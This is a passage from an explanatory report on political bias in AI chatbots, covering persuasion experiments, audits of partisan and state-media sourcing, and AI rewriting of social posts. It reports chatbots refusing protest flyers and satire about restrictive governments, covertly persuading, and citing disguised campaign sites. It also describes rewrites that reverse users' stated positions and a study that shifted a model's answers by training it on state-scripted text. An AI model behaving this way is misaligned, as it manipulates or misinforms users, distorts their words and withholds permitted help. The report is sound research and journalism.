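Chatbots instructed to persuade have much larger effects than the ones Potter and colleagues tested. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found, in experiments with 76,977 British adults, that a simple instruction to be persuasive shifted agreement with political statements by 8.3 points out of 100, and an instruction to use facts and evidence shifted it by 10.6. Part of the gap between these results and Potter's 1.5 to 2.3 points may be because many voters had firm views on Biden and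 Trump. Fisher's opinion ratings and budget shares are on different scales, so they cannot be compared directly with these figures.

In a preregistered experiment, Aldahoul and colleagues compared chatbots told to argue for a political side with chatbots given no side to argue for. Each of 1,523 Americans decided whether to support or oppose four proposals, on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Before most of these decisions, they talked with a chatbot for three minutes. For each topic, the researchers had picked models whose survey answers leaned furthest left or right. They told some to argue for that side, and the others only to stay on the subject and behave naturally.

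The models that argued for a side moved people 10.6 percentage points further toward it than the other models did. The models left to behave naturally had an estimated effect of −0.2 points, and the margin of error excluded even the smallest effect the team had decided in advance to treat as meaningful.

This is the strongest evidence so far against the idea that an ordinary chatbot's political lean influences its users. However, the main comparison sets left-leaning models against right-leaning ones, so if all of them pushed people slightly to the left, the effect would cancel out. Aldahoul and colleagues also compared each group with people who had talked to a balanced chatbot or to none. They again found no shift, but the results were too uncertain to rule out a small one. The lean that models show in survey answers may also never have come up in three minutes of conversation.

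The most obvious reason the election experiment had a different result is that Potter and colleagues required the models to give opinions. They also measured preferences in points out of 100, which can register smaller changes than a choice between "support" and "oppose". A direct test would use the same model, voters and questions, and vary only whether the chatbot has to give its opinion.

### What chatbots answered in 2026

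In June 2026, the Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots. According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the newspaper accessed the models directly, without any personal information about a user, and limited answers to 30 words. It then classified the arguments in each answer as left-leaning or right-leaning. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives these results:

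| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Just one of GPT-5.5's answers contained only right-leaning arguments. The model supported higher taxes on the wealthy and government health insurance for everyone. Like DeepSeek's model, it also argued against the death penalty, which most Americans support. Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers, and it was the only model to include an argument for the United States using its military to conquer territory.

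Two of the companies market their chatbots as alternatives to liberal ones. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built Arya on Christian values and conservative principles, and Elon Musk has promoted Grok as a counter to "woke" AI. Both chatbots still gave left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. The Decoder suggests Grok learned from the same data as its competitors, or from their output. On transgender rights, however, Grok gave only the right-leaning position, which matches Musk's public statements. The Decoder takes this as a sign that someone adjusted the model on that subject.

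The percentages are all consistent with a test of 30 questions, in which case one answer would change a model's score by about three points. The word limit may also have made the answers more one-sided than the ones people normally see, because a chatbot can more easily include the other side when it has several paragraphs. But Gemini's answers show that 30 words are enough for two arguments. Deciding what counts as balance is a more basic problem. The Decoder points out that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus, so giving both sides equal weight could make an answer less accurate.

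The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports on a study in which the company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. When ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave biased answers, these leaned left, while Grok's leaned mainly right. Grok's lean varies greatly by subject, so the choice of questions could explain why this result for Grok differs from the Washington Post's.

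Aldahoul and colleagues took the opening questions from 1,019 political conversations that people had with early versions of ChatGPT and put them to five newer models. Three other models then rated the answers as liberal, conservative or neutral. Grok 4.1 Fast's lean varied by topic. It was conservative on war and surveillance but liberal on criminal justice and the economy. Overall, 20.4% of its answers were liberal and 13.4% were conservative. Mistral Large 3 had the strongest lean, with 29.6% of its answers rated liberal and 6.0% conservative.

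Every model gave mostly neutral answers, from 64% for Mistral to nearly 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The questions people actually ask therefore seem to elicit less partisan answers than a short test of policy positions does. The ratings are rough, though. The three rating models averaged only 0.38 on an agreement scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also classified most of Grok's answers about alternative histories of Nazi Germany as conservative, which may reflect the available labels more than Grok's views on policy.

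### What the user reveals

The Washington Post's questions did not describe the person asking, but real users often reveal something about themselves. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tested how much this affects the answers in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*. They asked 12 models 573 questions about the election almost daily from July to November 2024. They worded each question in 22 ways, some of which began with a statement such as "I am a Democrat" or "I am Hispanic". The study collected 16 million responses, according to *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* (Kulp, 2025).

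On 11 August, for instance, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the healthcare debate, and its answers to a Democrat and a Republican covered many of the same topics but framed them differently. The answer to the Democrat began with Democrats' support for "expanded access and affordability", followed by Republicans' preference for market-based solutions. The answer to the Republican began with Republican priorities, which now included lower costs, and went on to health savings accounts and limits on lawsuits.

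The researchers measured such differences across the whole set using cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity that Alessa and colleagues used for summaries. Answers with similar meanings score close to 0. Answers to users with different identities were about 0.08 apart on average. Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers varied most and GPT-4's generally varied least, while GPT-4o's were especially sensitive to the user's party.

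Some of that distance is noise, because the models' answers to identical questions also varied slightly from day to day, even with random word choice turned off. The measure establishes that answers depend on who seems to be asking, but not whether a change favoured the user's side. The healthcare example is more informative about how the answers change.

Wording alone seems to matter less, at least for survey questions. Aldahoul and colleagues asked 33 models the same policy questions in several ways, for example with and without an instruction to answer as an American voter. Agreement between the answers to different wordings was about 0.7 on the same scale from chance to perfect agreement. When told to answer as AI systems, several models stopped taking positions, but the others gave mostly similar answers.

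Answers can also change without any new information from the user. In September 2024, Cen and colleagues saw lasting shifts in the answers of several Claude and GPT models, which no announced update explained. One shift replaced a comment that Kamala Harris had a "net unfavorable rating" with one that she faced challenges in public perception. Any measurement of a chatbot's politics, including the Washington Post's, can therefore go out of date quickly.

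Cen told Kulp that developers might give fairer political information by starting with a relatively generic answer and letting the conversation develop from there, instead of tailoring the first reply to the user.

### Slant, agreement or good information

A chatbot that agrees with whoever is using it can look politically biased. If most people who ask it about politics are liberals, its conversations will lean left overall, even if it would have agreed just as readily with conservatives. Like a writing assistant that follows its user, such a chatbot would mainly reinforce its users' existing views.

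Agreement with users cannot explain the Washington Post's results, because there was no user to agree with. It also explains only part of the election experiment's results. Potter and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus score how far each chatbot's replies favoured either candidate. The replies favoured Biden even when the user supported Trump, though more strongly when the user supported Biden. In participants' comments, 42 Biden supporters but only six Trump supporters said that the chatbot had mostly agreed with them. The conversations also moved Trump supporters toward Biden, which would not have happened if the chatbots had simply agreed with everyone.

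A user's questions can also make a model appear to lean politically. Someone who asks why a policy failed will get a list of failures, whatever the model's lean. Aldahoul and colleagues gave every model the same questions, so the differences between models cannot come from the users. But if those questions tended to assume a liberal view, they could still account for the average lean across all the models. Paired prompts control for this more directly by asking the same thing about both sides.

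Even a real change of opinion is not necessarily harmful, because voters may have learned something relevant. Several Trump supporters who moved toward Biden said the chatbot had made good points about his record. Participants' ratings of both candidates also rose, Biden's by 0.28 points on a ten-point scale and Trump's by 0.12, perhaps because the chatbots mentioned strengths of each that people hadn't known about.

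Learning is a less convincing explanation for Fisher's results. Two versions of the same model moved people in opposite directions on the same budget, and better information alone should not do that. The election experiment had no version that leaned toward Trump, so it cannot separate the effect of a slant from that of learning about the candidates. Researchers could check the chatbots' claims for accuracy and omissions, and give another group of voters the same facts in a balanced form.

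## Chatbot answers built on partisan and state-controlled sources

A voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate may get one side's campaign material, even though neither the voter nor the developer wanted it. Unlike in latent persuasion, whoever wrote the source web page meant to persuade, though that person may have had nothing to do with the chatbot.

Partisan and state-controlled material can reach a chatbot's answer in two ways. A chatbot with web access turns the question into a search, adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input, and has the model write an answer from that text. The reader usually gets links to those pages. The model may also have learned the material in training, in which case the reader has no link to follow.

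### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

Some American political groups run websites that resemble local newspapers. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested how often chatbots rely on these partisan sites, and its analysts published the results in Politico on 25 September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), NewsGuard collected 168 answers to election questions from seven chatbots. Of these answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site, and only one identified a cited site as partisan.

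| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

These percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, which would mean 17 such answers from ChatGPT and seven from Grok. Chance is unlikely to explain that ten-answer difference, but it could easily explain the four-answer difference between ChatGPT and Copilot.

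NewsGuard started from 12 known sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning, and asked questions involving them. This is a good way to test whether chatbots warn readers about these sites. It doesn't show how often voters would come across them, because people also ask about well-covered races, where chatbots have plenty of ordinary news to draw on.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The progressive networks published far more during the period, which could explain the gap even if the chatbots did not favor left-leaning sites. To test for such a bias, researchers would have to compare citations per published article.

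NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a browser extension, for $4.95 a month, that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Politico did not independently repeat the audit.

A later test by the broadcaster NPR found something similar with different sites. Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the "most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann. The Beacon is one of ten sites that each promote a single Democrat in a competitive race, and NPR could not find out who runs them. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News,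 NPR Finds* (2026), 19 answers cited the network, about half of those in the test.

ChatGPT's statement about McCann may be true. A site that covers only one candidate provides more detail about him than anyone provides about his rivals, so a chatbot that looks for detail will rank him first. The problem is avoidable, since Huo also reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites.

### Foreign propaganda and ordinary search

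Chatbots do better with foreign propaganda, at least when it makes a false claim that someone has already checked. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies and wrote two questions about each. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots with web access answered all 30 questions in July 2026.

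On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. NPR also ran the questions through ordinary search engines, counting a failure when the only relevant results on the first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines and cited state-controlled media at about the same rate. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the ones they addressed.

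NewsGuard did not compare the chatbots with search engines in its election audit, so an ordinary search might have brought up the same partisan sites just as often.

The two tests also required different things of the chatbots. A fact-check can refute a claim about a monastery, but a one-sided article about a real candidate may contain nothing to refute, so the chatbot would have to take into account who published it. Older models also had trouble with this. Lawfare describes a July 2024 NewsGuard audit in which ten models repeated stories from a Russian operation 31.75% of the time, without identifying sites such as the "Boston Times" as propaganda.

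AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, according to a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, cited by NPR. In NPR's own test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in the answers where Claude failed to debunk a story than in those where it succeeded. The sources may have caused these failures, or the stories may have had little other coverage.

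Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a much worse result from Forum AI's study of four chatbots, in which 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, but because the 90% figure combines all three faults, it doesn't show how many answers relied on poor sources.

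### How search changes sources and wording

Chatbots with web access can also differ in the sources they use. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems on 11,000 real search questions, 1,000 on each of 11 topics: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with web search, the same model without it, Google's AI Overviews, Perplexity's search with a Grok model, and ordinary Google search.

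GPT-4o-mini with search typically cited three sources per answer, whereas Google's results page lists nine or ten, so a single partisan page can account for a large part of the model's source material. Encyclopedias and other reference works made up 27.3% of its citations. Social media made up 0.1%, compared with 13.4% of ordinary Google results.

The researchers then checked whether each answer drew evenly on the sources it cited. They split the answers into single factual claims and used a language model to estimate how well each source supported them. The unevenness of an answer is

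EC = (1/K) × Σ |pₖ − p̄|

where K is the number of cited sources, pₖ is the average support that source k gives to the claims, and p̄ is the average of pₖ over all the sources. An EC of 0 means that the answer reflects every source equally. AI Overviews averaged 0.177 and GPT-4o-mini with search 0.164, but the difference was no longer significant when Huang and colleagues compared only questions that both had answered.

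Differences between types of source were clearer. In AI Overviews, social media and forum pages received 22.1 percentage points less coverage than the average source cited in the same answer, pages with a negative tone received 13.8 points less, and Wikipedia received 5.4 points more. An answer can therefore cite a varied list of links but mostly reflect one or two of them. This is not necessarily a fault, since the neglected pages may have been repetitive or unreliable.

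Long pages also seemed to receive more coverage than short ones, in large part because the researchers scored each source by its best-matching passage, and a long page has more passages to match. When they averaged over passages instead, the gap in AI Overviews shrank from 21.7 points to 1.1.

Search changed the wording too. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" fell from 2.5% of GPT-4o-mini's text without search to 1.5% with it, and made up 1.0% of the text in AI Overviews. Words such as "always" also became rarer, at 1.0% without search, 0.7% with it and 0.5% in AI Overviews, although Huang and colleagues describe confident language as preserved. The ratio of certain to tentative words rose from 0.39 to 0.49, so the answers became somewhat more assertive. If the source is a campaign site, readers get fewer cues that the site's claims are open to dispute.

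The study did not measure political slant. Its questions date from around 2018 and are mostly factual, so the results may not apply to questions about this year's candidates.

### State media in training data

Ceron and colleagues found an association between training text and political stance but could not establish that one caused the other. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) went further by adding text to a model and measuring the change in its answers. Its six studies, published in *Nature*, focus mainly on China.

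The researchers began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They searched for this text in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset taken from the web. They counted two documents as a match if the documents shared enough five-word sequences that human readers generally suspected copying.

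About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text, which is between 12 and 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia, depending on the counting method. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, because other websites had copied the wording. A developer who excluded official sites would miss most of the matching documents.

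Companies don't publish the training data of commercial models, so the team looked for traces of it in the output. They gave five GPT and Claude models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. The state phrases were probably in the models' training data.

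For the experiment that links such text to answers, Waight and colleagues used Llama 2, an open model from Meta that had seen very little Chinese. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of documents:

- news articles scripted by the government
- other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same period
- ordinary Chinese web text from CulturaX

They then gave every version the same English post-training and asked it about Chinese politics. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's, which would happen about half the time if the added text had made no difference. When questioned in Chinese, the version trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time. The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the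 original model answered yes, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country.

Any Chinese text might make a model more favorable to China, but the comparison between the three sets shows that scripted news has an additional effect. The size of that effect in a commercial model is uncertain because Llama 2 was trained on the added articles last, and models tend to be influenced most by recent training data. In an ordinary training run, the same articles would be scattered among billions of other documents.

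The effect was strongest in Chinese, so the researchers looked for it in commercial models by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that both were in the same language, and had nine research assistants choose the one more favourable to China. The assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8%, which is close to chance, for questions unrelated to China.

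The gap was bigger in larger models. Another model rated the Chinese answer as more favourable in 72.6% of comparisons for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o. The pattern also held for real users' questions about Xi or the Communist Party. These models are now old, but the team reports replicating the main tests on the newest models available at publication.

Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives the example of asking ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. In English, it answered that China is not generally considered one, while in Chinese it answered that this depends on the definition of "democracy". NewsGuard found a smaller gap when it tested how often chatbots spread false claims that favour China, which was 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English.

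To see whether the pattern extends beyond China, Waight and colleagues compared 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models answered questions about the country's government more favourably in its own language than in English. This is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways. But the pattern did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it isn't simply that some languages produce more favourable answers.

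The researchers found no evidence that governments had been trying to influence chatbots. The Chinese articles were meant for Chinese readers, and the effect on models seems to be a by-product. A developer under a government's control can produce a much stronger slant. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese company, gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions.

### Refusing to criticise some governments

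In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, a body set up to review Meta's content decisions, tested whether models treat governments differently according to their speech laws. It asked ten models from six companies for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in five places with restrictive speech laws (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five with permissive ones (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States).

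The models refused 34% of the requests about restrictive places and 14% of those about permissive ones. The researchers sent every request in English from Australia, where the restrictive laws do not apply. Gemini 3 Pro still cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy as its reason for refusing to make a flyer about the king. The Oversight Board warns that such explanations are unreliable because the model generates them like any other text.

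These refusals may have little to do with state media in training data. When models did give opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments than restrictive ones, the opposite of what training on propaganda should produce. They also more often advised against protesting in restrictive countries, but usually because of the danger to the protester. Caution learned in post-training could explain both the advice and the refusals. The Oversight Board leaves the cause open, and mentions biased data and deliberate restrictions as other possibilities.

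Someone in Brisbane gets more help with a flyer against Donald Trump than with one against Xi Jinping. This result applies to models accessed directly, with the cloud providers' extra filters turned off, so consumer chatbots may behave differently.

### From answers to readers

These audits measured what models cite, write or refuse to write, but none measured whether anyone's opinion changed. A February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, cited by Novaknown, found that 13% of American adults use chatbots to get news, but that figure does not measure the effect on their opinions. Readers are also unlikely to discover a partisan source by themselves. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier Pew study in which people clicked on a source in Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits.

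The history experiment by Shu and colleagues suggests that a small effect is possible, but unlike those readers, many voters already prefer one side.

Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning voters in a little-known race to four groups. One group would read an answer based on a partisan site, with an ordinary link to it. Another would read the same answer with the site owner's name and political ties beside the link. A third would read an answer to the same question based on independent reporting, and a fourth would see a normal page of search results. The researchers would ask all four groups about the candidates immediately afterward and again just before the election.

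Such an experiment would have to be large. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d between two groups requires about 15.7/d² people in each. The default history summaries had an effect of d = 0.14, and detecting an effect that size would take about 800 people per group, or 3,200 across four groups.

Testing the influence of state media needs a different design, because people who ask in Chinese differ from people who ask in English. Researchers could translate a model's Chinese and English answers into one language, as Waight and colleagues did for their raters, and randomly assign readers to see either the Chinese or the English set. Any difference between the two groups' opinions of the Chinese government would then come from the answers.

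### Showing who is behind a source

For retrieved pages, the most direct remedy is to name each site's owner beside the citation. In Alaska's Senate race, for instance, local journalists had already identified the groups behind two of the lookalike sites, so a chatbot could have named them. American Independent Media was behind the Alaska Independent, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind the Alaska Navigator. NewsGuard's extension instead adds reliability ratings to the answers, but only for paying users, and readers must also trust the rater's judgement.

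Huang and colleagues suggest that systems should also indicate how varied their sources are. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told Huo that the ethical course would be for the sites to disclose their funding, or at least that they are linked. Operators who disguise a campaign as a newspaper have little reason to disclose either.

Training data needs other measures, since there is no citation to label. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher at Esade Business School in Barcelona, told the Associated Press that developers could avoid treating thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent sources, and could test models in several languages. Most of the state text in CulturaX came from other websites that had copied it, so removing copies would probably achieve more than blocking official sites. Developers could also make answers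 match across languages, for example by translating every question into English, but Waight and colleagues point out that this would hide the differences without removing the influence.

To address refusals, the Oversight Board wants companies to tell users when a law or government request has affected an answer and to publish the government requests they receive.

The developers have mostly defended their products or described general policies. After the test of foreign propaganda, Google told NPR that it disagreed with the method and that such questions were "rare". OpenAI pointed to its written rules for models, which call for evidence from reliable sources, and Anthropic said that Claude is designed to note when claims are disputed. Microsoft encouraged users to check sources, and its summaries stopped appearing for the questions they had failed on, though this does not fix similar questions.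 Several AI companies did not immediately reply to the Associated Press about the Oversight Board's study, and Anthropic and OpenAI did not comment on the research in *Nature*.

In these replies, no company commits to naming the owners of the sites it cites. The owner of the Kalamazoo Beacon is unknown, but a chatbot could tell readers that, and also that all 16 of the site's articles are about the same candidate.

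## AI that rewrites and explains posts on social networks

AI on social networks can change what one person communicates to another, by rewriting the writer's post or explaining it to the reader. For more than two years, LinkedIn had a button that improved users' posts, and X has one called "Explain this post", which asks the chatbot Grok for background. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Stratis Tsirtsis and colleagues tested both kinds of tool for bias and modelled how far a bias in people's posts could spread.

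In one hypothetical example, a user who mildly favours using AI in schools drafts a post saying it "might be a useful tool". The AI's rewrite urges readers to embrace AI and revolutionise education for every student. The user finds this more engaging and publishes it. One such edit hardly matters, but the same model may be editing millions of posts in the same direction.

### Nine models told to keep the meaning

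The researchers took human-written texts from two public collections of texts labeled as for or against their topics. One collection contains Twitter posts on abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. The other contains single sentences from the web on eight topics, including gun control and the death penalty. Abortion appears in both, so together they cover 13 topics.

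The researchers asked nine models to improve the Twitter posts and turn the web sentences into posts. Eight were open models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families, and the ninth was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In the system prompt, the researchers instructed the models to write clearly and concisely "while keeping the user's voice and meaning". They worded each request in three ways, for example asking for a "more engaging" or "more polished" post, and collected five answers to each wording. Unlike the models in most of the writing-assistant experiments, these were not told to argue for a side, so a consistent shift in their edits is unintended bias.

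To measure a shift, the researchers gave every text an opinion score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Five programs each compared the text's meaning with two averages, one for all the texts labelled "in favour" and one for all those labelled "against":

score = e^(s₁/τ) / (e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₀/τ))

Here s₁ is the text's cosine similarity to the "in favour" average and s₀ is its cosine similarity to the "against" average. The constant τ sets how sharply the score responds to the difference between s₁ and s₀. A text equally similar to both averages scores 0.5. The final score averages the five programs' scores, giving more weight to the more accurate programs. If an original post scores x and its rewrite scores y, the bias of that edit is y − x.

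Google's Gemma 3 12B shifted posts toward "in favour" on every Twitter topic except atheism, which it shifted posts against. The other models showed broadly similar patterns, although some of their shifts were not statistically significant. The team's own announcement, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions the models favoured, and atheism and the death penalty among those they disfavoured.

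### Posts that changed sides

The main analysis leaves out rewrites that ended up on the opposite side from the original, because users would probably not publish them. On some topics these flips were common, and they mostly went in one direction. The table shows the share of texts on each side that flipped:

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, against → in favour | Gemma 3 12B, in favour → against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against → in favour | GPT-5.6 Luna, in favour → against |
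|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |

Being in favour of "climate change" here means acknowledging that it is happening. GPT-5.6 Luna reversed the stance of a text less often than Gemma on most topics, but it still did so for about one in five posts against feminism and one in five arguments against gun control.

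Some rewrites reverse a post's position because the model misreads it. One user sarcastically called cracking summer ice "SO ALARMING" and tagged the post as a climate hoax. Ministral's version reported new research on thinning ice and ended with the tag #ClimateAction. Llama 3.1 8B turned a post calling abortion murder into a tribute to a strong woman, tagged #ProChoice. A user who read the rewrite would probably notice either change, but the smaller shifts that remain in the main analysis are easier to miss.

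*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports that when three models revised 86 student essays on self-driving cars, they changed the meaning significantly, even when asked to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so America was perhaps not ready for such cars. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

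AI assistance can also make writing more neutral. In a separate experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and heavy use of AI raised the number of neutral essays by nearly 70%. The heavy users often had the model generate the text, whereas Tsirtsis's models started from a finished post that already took a position.

### What the opinion score measures

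The programs classified the stance of about 87% of the Twitter posts and 90% of the web sentences correctly. Errors at that rate cannot easily explain why Gemma flipped 61% of the posts against feminism and almost none of those in favour, unless the programs tend to misclassify polished prose as supportive. The researchers checked accuracy only on human-written texts, so the programs' accuracy on a model's rewrites is unknown.

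A higher score means that the programs classify a text as being on one side with more confidence, not necessarily that the opinion is stronger. In one example, a user wrote in a post tagged #feminist that wanting a better world for everyone apparently made her ugly. Llama's version was proud and free of irony, and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97. The rewrite is easier to recognise as feminist, but the original author may have been just as committed.

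The atheism scores are especially hard to interpret. A post that only quoted three of the Ten Commandments scored 0.24. Ministral's rewrite, a cheerful reminder that God's law protects people, scored 0.07. Neither text mentions atheism, so the lower score reflects more religious language rather than a stronger argument against atheists.

To check that the scores respond to politics, the researchers added a sentence describing Gemma's political views to its system prompt, in six versions from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. As the sentence became more liberal, the rewrites became more favourable to Clinton and less favourable to Trump. As it became more conservative, the bias in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed.

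Without any such sentence, however, Gemma's edits favoured both Clinton and Trump. A simple left-wing lean would not produce this, but a tendency to make posts more pleasant might. Posts against a politician are often hostile, and a model asked to polish them may remove some of the opposition along with the hostility. Posts in favour of atheism often mock religion, so the same tendency would make them sound less atheist. Researchers could test this by comparing hostile and friendly posts on the same side of an issue. If Gemma weakened only the hostile ones, the bias would come more from tone than from politics.

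Human readers would provide a better measure of the edits' effects. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 11,091 people judged political paragraphs without knowing which had involved AI. They saw AI-assisted writers as more opinionated. This supports the idea that such edits change how readers see a writer's views, but it does not confirm the direction of the shifts on Tsirtsis's topics.

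### Stated opinions are a poor guide to edits

A model's stated opinions only partly predict the bias in its edits, so testers can't rely on asking for its opinions alone. Tsirtsis and colleagues had the models write a statement about each topic, beginning with "I believe that", and scored the statements the same way as the edits. Across combinations of model and topic, the correlation between the stated opinion and the bias in edits was 0.41.

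The correlation is moderate. Differences in stated opinion account for about 17% of the variation in editing bias (the square of the correlation). The published comparison of Twitter posts covers only five models on six topics, or 30 combinations, so the margin of error for the correlation is wide, from about 0.06 to 0.67, even if every combination is treated as independent.

The models' stated opinions of atheism were positive, but their edits tended to shift users' posts against it. A tester who had only asked for their opinions would have predicted the opposite bias. Many political tests of chatbots, including the Washington Post's, rely on questions about policy views. Their results may describe fairly well how a chatbot answers such questions and still be misleading about how it edits other people's text. A company that offers an editing tool would have to test the edits themselves,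 topic by topic.

### How a small shift can grow

To estimate what biased edits might do to public opinion, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a model that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. In this model, each person starts with an opinion and updates it in rounds, each time taking a weighted average of their starting opinion and the opinions their contacts currently express. The weight on the starting opinion is called stubbornness, and it ranges from 0, where a person adopts the average view of their contacts, to 1, where they never change their opinion.

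The researchers inserted AI between the opinion a person holds and the opinion others see:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, from 0 to 1, and λᵢ is that person's stubbornness. Wᵢⱼ is the share of the social influence on person i that comes from contact j, so each person's shares add up to 1. The function f turns the contact's real opinion into the one that appears in the edited post. Without AI, f(x) = x, and the equation is the original Friedkin-Johnsen rule.

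For the mathematical analysis, the researchers used a simple edit:

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

The number ν is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged. The AI moves every other opinion toward ν, and m is the weight it keeps on the original. With m = 0.9, an edited post keeps 90% of the writer's opinion and takes the other 10% from ν. The effect is the same as giving everyone an extra contact whose opinion is always ν.

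Suppose the average starting opinion is 0.5, the AI's neutral point is 0.7, m is 0.9 and everyone has a stubbornness of 0.3. If the AI edits everyone's posts once, the average opinion they express rises from 0.50 to 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.52. This shift of 0.02 affects only the posts, since nobody has read them yet.

After reading the posts, people give a weight of 0.3 to their starting opinion and 0.7 to what they have read, so the average opinion becomes 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.514. In the next round, they write from these changed opinions, and the AI shifts their posts again. The average rises to about 0.523, then 0.528, and eventually levels off at about 0.538.

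The long-run average, X, is the value that no longer changes from one round to the next:

X = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × (0.9X + 0.07)

This simplifies to 0.37X = 0.199, so X ≈ 0.538. Opinions have therefore moved by 0.038, almost twice the one-off shift in the posts. The general formula is

long-run shift = (1 − λ) / (1 − m(1 − λ)) × one-off shift

In the example, the multiplier is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.89. It exceeds 1 only if m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. With m at 0.9, people must have a stubbornness below about 0.47, and above that level the network weakens the bias:

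| Stubbornness (λ) | Multiplier | Long-run shift in opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.74 | 0.095 |
| 0.3 | 1.89 | 0.038 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.018 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.008 |

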